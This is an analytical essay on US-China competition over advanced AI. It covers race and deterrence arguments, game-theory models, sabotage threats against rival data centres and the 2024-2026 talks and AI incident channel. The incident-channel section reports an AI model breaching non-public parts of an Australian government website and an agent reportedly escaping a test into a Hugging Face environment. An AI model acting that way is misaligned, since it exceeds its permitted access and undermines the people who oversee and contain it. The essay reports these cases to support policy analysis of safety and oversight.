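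The companies have a motive for describing a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes what OpenAI and Google told the US government in March 2025, when it asked for advice on its forthcoming Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that the outcome of a global competition would depend on policy decisions. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban said that the United States might otherwise lose to China, but it did not become law.

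Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any safety rule. He thinks it fails even as an argument about national security, because a lead in AI doesn't last. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

Rendall and colleagues suspect that some people who promote the race believe in it and that others deliberately exaggerate the threat. They compare these promoters to earlier groups that had privileged information and something to gain from alarm. That description would also fit the Air Force during the missile gap.

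Ó hÉigeartaigh claims that Americans spread the story and that it is false, but the lobbying is evidence only for the first claim, because a company can have a selfish reason to say something true. The companies didn't invent the whole story. In 2022, two and a half years before OpenAI used the same words, Jake Sullivan described China as "determined to overtake" the United States, and the 2030 date comes from China's own plan. The American version recasts a Chinese ambition to lead an industry as an attempt to reach superintelligence and dominate the world.

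"Almost entirely" may also be too strong, because Abiri finds that people in China as well as the United States use the race to argue against regulation.

### The case for racing anyway

The usual reply is that China will race once it understands what is at stake, even if it isn't racing now. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought that superintelligence would give its owner complete dominance and that an authoritarian state might use it to make its rule permanent. He concluded that the United States had to build it first, with a large enough lead to give some of it up and slow down for safety at the critical moment.

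Armstrong and colleagues' model lends some support to the last point, because the leading team takes more care when it is further ahead. But the lead has to be large, and nobody knows whether the estimated eight months would be enough to make a superintelligence safe.

Rendall and colleagues raise other difficulties. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States finished, and would then either accept American terms or lose a war whose damage would be bearable. He also assumes that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest. Even a democratic government could become a dictatorship at home if it controlled the only superintelligence.

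China's silence proves little, because a government with a secret project would not announce it. But the project would be hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman expect it to need enormous data centres. Other countries could watch for their construction by satellite, as they once did for missile silos, and monitor electricity use and movements of chips.

Some people who advise on American strategy leave the question open. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* asks whether China is truly racing for the frontier, whether AI will keep accelerating towards superintelligence or level off, and whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy to copy. The last question may matter most, because if a rival can copy a breakthrough within months, being first brings very little advantage and neither country needs to know much about the other's ambitions.

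Public evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI and that some Chinese companies want superintelligence, but that the state has not yet fully backed them. Rendall and colleagues think it might feel compelled to if the American story becomes widely believed.

### Why being first might matter so much

Most technological leads shrink as others catch up. A lead in the race to superintelligence might grow instead, because AI already helps engineers write and test the next generation of AI. If this loop ran fast enough, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, a small lead could become an enormous one before anyone could respond. Rendall and colleagues report fears that the winner could then find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation that discourages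 great powers from attacking each other.

When the stakes are this high, a state needs less suspicion of its rival to start racing, and if the prize is big enough, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. AI also makes suspicion hard to dispel. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI's abilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could each conclude that they would probably win a war against the other. One of them might not know that the other had already broken into its networks.

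The decisive military advantage that countries might race to win may not exist. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country disarm a nuclear rival in a single strike. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep important systems off networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological and chemical weapons. But Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it wrongly feared losing its deterrent.

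Sarah Kreps comes closest to Meserole's argument of 2018. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states know little about each other's capabilities and may miscalculate. A faster, more transparent race could therefore be safer than a slower, less transparent one. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners. A country trying to win also has good reasons to hide how close it is, so speeding up the race, as Kreps proposes, could make it less transparent.

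Even full transparency might only postpone the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which perfect information can calm states early on, when nobody is close to AGI, but has the opposite effect near the end. A state that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy its own system before it is safe, because it expects to lose everything otherwise. The paper proposes combining inspection with an agreement to share the prize, so that coming second is no longer a disaster.

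### A dilemma of trust

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that they count against it. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, then China would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it finished, by force if necessary.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this danger and see a problem with each. First, China might not have recognized what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race. Second, the project might stay secret, but it is probably too big for that. Third, China might hold off because it thought it could win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time for safety.

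Better security wouldn't solve the problem, because if China could no longer keep up by stealing American research, it would have a stronger reason to attack. An AI that could defeat every army on earth would also be the most dangerous system to lose control of. Even if its makers kept control, they could use it to take over their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face what they call a "trust dilemma", which is another name for the stag hunt. Each prefers mutual restraint, and each will race only if it expects the other to. They illustrate it with these payoffs, the first number in each pair being the first state's:

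| | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| **First state holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **First state races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back alone, which contradicts their text, so the numbers are swapped here.) If a state thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2 × (1 − *p*) + *p*. Racing is better only when *p* is above 8/9, or about 89 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspection could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

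They also give a much less comforting example. In it, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and is 90 per cent sure that it can control it. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building therefore carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 20 per cent for waiting, so the United States builds. It would do so whenever it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence above 10 per cent.

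The example leaves out the other dangers of racing, which account for the difference between 89 per cent and 10 per cent. If building also carried a 15 per cent chance of a ruinous war, its total risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 per cent, and waiting would again be the better choice. So the trust dilemma exists only for governments that believe in these dangers. A president who thought that AI was easy to control and that China would never dare to attack would see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

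Other models show how much depends on such assumptions. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse. A 2025 RAND model lets policymakers compare strategies by weighing the expected benefits of moving first against the perceived risks. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. These models use different numbers as inputs, so the mathematics alone cannot show which is right.

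Inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise without exposing the state's secrets. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have argued that this balance is hardest to strike with technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. In the 2025 collection, they therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on ways to make military AI recognisable.

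Katzke and Futerman use Vaynman and Volpe's framework and agree with them about AI in general, but they make an exception for superintelligence. A project to build it would stand out from ordinary AI work, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because nobody has built it. The exception holds only while the project needs the largest data centres. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or do it with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make this possible in the long run.

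### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to prevent a race in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting that rival gain sole control of a superintelligence, perhaps by secretly spoiling its training runs or physically attacking its data centres.

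They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their strategy also included keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and competing hard enough not to fall behind. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that if China were on the verge of superintelligence, the United States might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. They expected rival leaders to reason similarly about an American project.

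In game terms, the proposal is meant to remove the reward for racing alone. If rivals will wreck any attempt at dominance, a state gains nothing by trying, and it no longer has to trust anyone.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims that critics had treated as one. The first is that this balance already exists, because China would act to avoid losing its power and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The second is that governments should try to strengthen it, so that both countries develop AI slowly and safely under the threat of sabotage. Trying to strengthen the balance could be a bad idea even if it already exists.

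RAND researchers have made the fullest criticism, beginning with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr's later essay restates its main objections. Neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat is hard to believe. Intelligence on a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could probably prevent the attack. Worst of all, each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

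The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails. As Mazarr points out, nuclear deterrence depended on both sides being able to strike back after an attack, which made striking first pointless. MAIM is supposed to work through first strikes.

The objection about intelligence seems the most serious. American agencies could not agree about Soviet missiles in 1960, even though missiles can be photographed. An official deciding whether to sabotage a training run would have to judge what a computer program might soon be able to do. Supporters can fairly answer that a threat need not be precise to make a government hesitate. But a vague threat may also lead that government to hide its work, and its rival would then know even less.

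### Restraint and resilience instead

Mazarr doubts that there will be a sudden leap to superintelligence for anyone to sabotage. He expects it to arrive in many small steps, and to reach some fields long before others, so no country could gain complete domination in a single moment. He therefore wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI. He also wants the United States to gather as much intelligence as possible on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and AI infrastructure much harder to damage.

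Parts of this plan could still alarm a rival. Beijing would have trouble telling whether the United States was investing to avoid falling behind or to win. Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure to protect it from attack. That is sensible defence, but it would make the inspections that Katzke and Futerman rely on much harder, because inspectors would have trouble finding the hidden data centres too.

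Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put still more weight on resilience. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster during the race, rather than to win or slow it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that American policymakers could lower the risk of a preventive war by making adversaries more confident that the United States would not use powerful AI to trample them. Adversaries would need only enough confidence to decide against attacking, not certainty.

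Restraint is hard to show convincingly. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing to fight. A promise about AI would be even harder to interpret, since much of what a government did to keep it would happen inside a data centre.

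Other games show what players do when they believe the first to finish takes everything. *Intelligence Rising*, which a group of academics has run and refined since 2019, casts players as government leaders and company executives during the development of advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's designers found that companies generally end up racing, and that they stress safety to governments while often neglecting it themselves. In the game, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use force to keep the leader from deploying its AI.

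*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' recommendations also depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

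These games are weak evidence of what real governments would do, because the designers decide what the technology can do and the players risk nothing. But the games suggest that people with the same facts can choose very differently depending on how large they think the prize is. This fits the claim that describing AI competition as a decisive race could help cause such a race.

### The Mythos warning

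In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from general release. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first. The announcement was a warning, but every government also learned from it that an American company had a powerful tool for breaking into computers.

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman cite the essay as one that gives China and Russia clear grounds to fear for their security. A Chinese official who had read it might have seen the Mythos announcement as a display of strength as well as a safety notice.

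In Ding's model, such a warning can lead a competing laboratory to speed up, but a similar effect on a government would be hard to prove. China already wanted better AI, so a bigger Chinese programme after April 2026 would not show that Mythos had caused it. Washington's rule on renting chips came seven months after the announcement, but it continued a policy that began in 2022. It would be better evidence if officials cited Mythos when asking for money or relaxing a safety rule, as Chinese military writers once cited AlphaGo.

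Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share solutions to AI safety problems as well as their worries. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for keeping AI under control. Publishing such a method would reveal less about a laboratory's lead than announcing a dangerous new ability. But a rival that learns a safer way to build powerful AI might build it sooner.

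## US-China talks on AI and the incident channel agreed in 2026

The United States could advise the Soviet Union on nuclear locks because the two already had ways of talking to each other. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI only in May 2024. Since then the two governments have endorsed human control of nuclear weapons and promised a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The promised dialogue and incident channel come close to the bilateral channels Meserole wanted. They are confidence-building measures, which make a state's actions easier for others to understand. If suspicion drives the competition, they ought to slow it at least a little.

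### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been bringing experts from both countries together for unofficial talks since 2019, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits them with helping to lay the groundwork for the official ones.

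The two delegations came to Geneva for different reasons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as specialised talks on a dangerous technology. China saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan later said the Chinese officials saw any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".

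Sullivan had given them some reason to, having said less than two years earlier that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. A government with that aim could be sincere about the dangers of AI and still make proposals that could leave China further behind.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame mismatched delegations and want each side to send both senior officials and technical experts. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest.

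In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a much smaller promise than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how some accounts describe it. The Lima wording still allows either country to use AI to analyse warnings of an attack, even if its president then has only ten minutes to decide how to respond.

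The statement committed Washington to nothing new, since its 2022 nuclear policy already required a human in the loop. Beijing had not publicly stated such a position before, so the Americans learned a little more from the statement than the Chinese did. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal". Sixteen days later, the United States widened its export controls on chips.

### Three summits in 2026

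Sullivan urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. The new administration held no official talks devoted to AI for more than a year and a half, according to Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*.

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, as The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. He expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Officials discussed AI about four months after the visit, in September, during the eighth round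 of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) describes this as the first AI dialogue under that arrangement.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the main agreement. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the two sides had chosen the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still used "artificial intelligence".

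| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024** | Raised the risks of AI and China's misuse of it | Objected to American restrictions on AI |
| **Lima, November 2024** | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| **Beijing, May 2026** | Talks on keeping powerful models from non-state groups | A dialogue between the two governments |
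| **Washington, September 2026** | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI dialogue, an incident channel and a planned memorandum on military crisis communications |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | AI must always remain under human control |

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the understanding in three ways in the interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

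These are different promises. If a commander orders an attack by a thousand drones that then choose their own targets, the commander keeps the third promise, because a human launched the operation, but breaks the first. The difference matters to the Pentagon, which wants to spend more than $50 billion on autonomous weapons.

China's account is even vaguer. According to Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. The report doesn't mention military decisions, the dialogue or the channel. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

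There is no public sign that the November round took place, or that the channel is working yet. As of 17 November, two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a date for the round, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They may have met privately, or counted the conversations in Shenzhen as the round. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

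### What an alert could settle

The best argument for a channel is that AI accidents can look like attacks. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) mentions another case, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into an environment run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an American model got into a Chinese ministry's systems, officials there would have to decide whether a company had made a mistake or the American government was spying on them.

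Some Cold War experience is encouraging. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were in the air. The Soviet leadership had little reason to doubt him, and had some means of checking because Soviet warships were following the American fleet.

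An AI incident would give the other side much less evidence to examine. Suppose American engineers find a Chinese AI agent inside an electricity company's network, and officials think an accident and an attack equally likely. They also believe Beijing would report four accidents in five and would pass off one attack in five as an accident. If Beijing then reports an accident, the chance that it was an attack falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. But if Beijing would pass off four attacks in five as accidents, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

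So Beijing's report helps only if a false one would be harder or riskier to send than a true one. Expecting practical help as well, such as activity logs and a means of shutting the agent down, would make a false report harder because an attacker would be reluctant to hand those over. If only one attack in 20 came with such help, and accidents came with it as often as before, the chance that the incident was an attack would fall to about 6 per cent.

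Once a channel exists, the absence of a report is also evidence. With the first set of numbers, if no report arrives, the chance of an attack rises to 80 per cent. But Beijing might be silent because the laboratory had not told it about an accident. If the government hears of only half of all accidents, and so reports two in five, silence should raise the chance of an attack to just 57 per cent. American officials who did not know this would greatly overestimate the chance of an attack.

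The Australian case suggests the problem is real. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September. A hotline between capitals would not have helped during those three months unless OpenAI had told Washington.

Even a prompt and honest alert would reveal little about the larger competition. A government that reported an escape would be admitting that it had an agent capable of escaping, which is one reason to keep quiet. But its rival would not learn how the government's best models compared with its own, what the government's armed forces planned to do with them, or whether its leaders would settle for parity. In stag hunt terms, a channel can keep a state from mistaking an accident for proof that its rival is hostile, but it can't help the state estimate how likely the rival was to arm in the first place.

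### Thresholds, staff and checks

Neither government has published a definition of a serious incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed this out the day after the September summit, and EconoTimes reported the same seven weeks later. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for sending an alert and a shared understanding of how to respond to one.

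If the threshold for using the channel were low, governments would have to report every laboratory mishap. Most reports would be trivial, but each would reveal a weakness, and companies would complain about giving information to a competitor. If the threshold were high, officials might use the channel so rarely that they forgot how it worked. A sensible rule would depend more on where the effects fall than on how capable the model is. A government would use the channel if an agent from its country had entered the other country's networks or looked likely to. Misbehavior confined to a model's own laboratory could usually wait for the regular dialogue.

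*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body that would start with shared definitions, then exchange routine information about risks and domestic rules, set procedures for notification, and review incidents afterwards. The routine exchanges would help American officials find out whether Beijing's silence meant anything. The reviews would let each side compare what the other had said at the time with what came out later.

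Staffing for the talks looks unsettled. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in 2024, but Treasury Secretary Bessent leads it now. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet, and its spokeswoman suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

Using trade negotiators has some advantages. They meet often, and they have authority from their presidents. Beijing can also bring up export controls in the same talks, which may make it more willing to discuss safety than it was in Geneva. But trade officials can't judge whether developers have lost control of a model, and a dispute over tariffs could end the AI talks too.

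Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that unless agencies can test models, set thresholds and authorise a response, an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". It accepts that distrust is the deeper problem, but says divided bureaucracies help explain why political goodwill often achieves nothing, especially in Washington, where senior officials change with each administration.

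China's foreign ministry announced in September that the two armed forces would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An incident involving an AI agent might not be obviously civilian or military at first, so each country's civilian and military officials would need to talk to each other before contacting the other country.

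An incident channel also works only if both governments answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers over an existing secure line, and Beijing refused. China has tended to withdraw contact when it is displeased, which is when American officials consider contact most useful.

Verification is the hardest problem. Neither country has offered inspections to back up its promises about nuclear weapons and military decisions. An inspector could see an officer with a button at a command post, but a software update could make the button unnecessary the next day. The officer might also approve whatever the computer recommended. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar whose views appear in AI Safety in China, wants to build on the nuclear promise with more detailed, operational rules for assessing and controlling risk.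 Such rules would at least give each side a standard to ask about. He also wants other nuclear powers to join. Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022, so Russia's agreement would add the most.

### Seeing it from the other side

Many scholars have recommended that officials and voters learn to take the rival's point of view. If Butterfield was right that people can't see how threatening they look to others, doing this should make them less fearful.

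Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested the idea in *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, published in World Politics in 2024. They ran parallel survey experiments on members of the public in China and the United States, giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the questions to measure how the wording affected their answers. Studying both countries matters because a security dilemma needs two sides, and most such research surveys only Americans.

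The study found that people in both countries did think in the way the security dilemma requires. But considering the other side's perspective helped less than scholars had claimed, and it could backfire when people saw the rival as a threat to their own country's identity and goals.

Understanding a rival calms people if they learn that it is afraid, but not if they learn that its aims conflict with their own. An American who tries to see Taiwan as Beijing does, for example, may come away with a better idea of how much China wants it. Sullivan understood that the Chinese delegation thought his proposals were a trap, but that didn't make the proposals more welcome in Beijing or persuade him to drop the chip controls.

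The experiments tested ordinary citizens rather than negotiators or military commanders. Officials know more and have seen more crises, but a 2022 review by Kertzer found that leaders and the public respond to experiments more similarly than people usually assume. Public opinion also matters directly if politicians fear looking weak, as American presidents did over the missile gap. The findings are a reason to doubt that dialogue works by producing sympathy. But they are little evidence against an incident channel, because its users need to recognise accidents, which they can do even if they dislike each other.

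### Talking while competing

The talks appear not to have changed the competition. On Monday 16 November, the Commerce Department announced its rule on renting chips, which took effect that Thursday, the day Trump and Xi met. Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

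Two governments can agree not to let a machine start a war and still compete as hard as they like. But an agreement that doesn't address competition can't do much to slow it down. Trump has also tied safety rules to competition. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, he was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

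The promises are also easy to make. The Pentagon already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so the United States can accept a loose version of the Shenzhen understanding without changing anything. A state that planned to hand its weapons over to AI would also have reason to make the same promise. Formal models suggest that such promises can still help, but only if some states would rather admit to being hawkish than hide it, and neither government has shown any sign of that preference.

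The two countries disagree about global rules as well. Two days after the September agreement became public, a reporter asked whether talks between two countries were enough to govern AI. China's foreign ministry replied on 28 September that it was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October, foreign minister Wang Yi called for "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

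The Trump administration had told the UN a year earlier that it rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI. It prefers to work with friendly countries, and in November the United States and nine others signed a declaration on AI. Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reports that Beijing then complained about closed and exclusive circles. American officials can suspect that China wants UN rules because they would constrain the leading country, while Chinese officials can suspect that the United States opposes them because it leads, and both are probably partly right.

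Yet the two governments worry about many of the same things. McGlynn, Ding and their co-authors (2025) compared more than 40 Chinese and American policy and company documents in the original languages and found a fair amount of overlap in how the two sides see the risks. MacCarthy and Schonander would build on that overlap with a modest exchange of technical methods, leaving out export controls and anything that looks like an arms-control treaty. Bessent similarly wants the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

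This is more promising than a pledge in one respect, because Chinese engineers can try out an American testing method themselves without having to trust the people who supplied it. But a narrow agenda leaves out what each side cares about most, and the Chinese delegation at Geneva showed how quickly it could change the subject.

*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular meetings. People who have met before know whom to call and what the other side means by an "incident", and they may notice when something is out of character. Building this familiarity doesn't require trust, but it is very hard to do during an emergency.

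Godek and Elmgren take as their model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed encounters between their ships and aircraft since 1998. They conclude that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it is regular and narrow in subject. The record is less consistent than this suggests, because China suspended the meetings in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. They resumed with the same rules and much the same agenda, which was easier than starting again.

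By that standard, November 2026 went fairly well. Beijing objected to the new chip rule but did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting or renounce the dialogue. Xi had other reasons to be patient, since he was hosting a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders and wanted tariff cuts. The dialogue will be better tested if the two governments quarrel when no summit is due and an AI agent is found operating where it isn't authorized.
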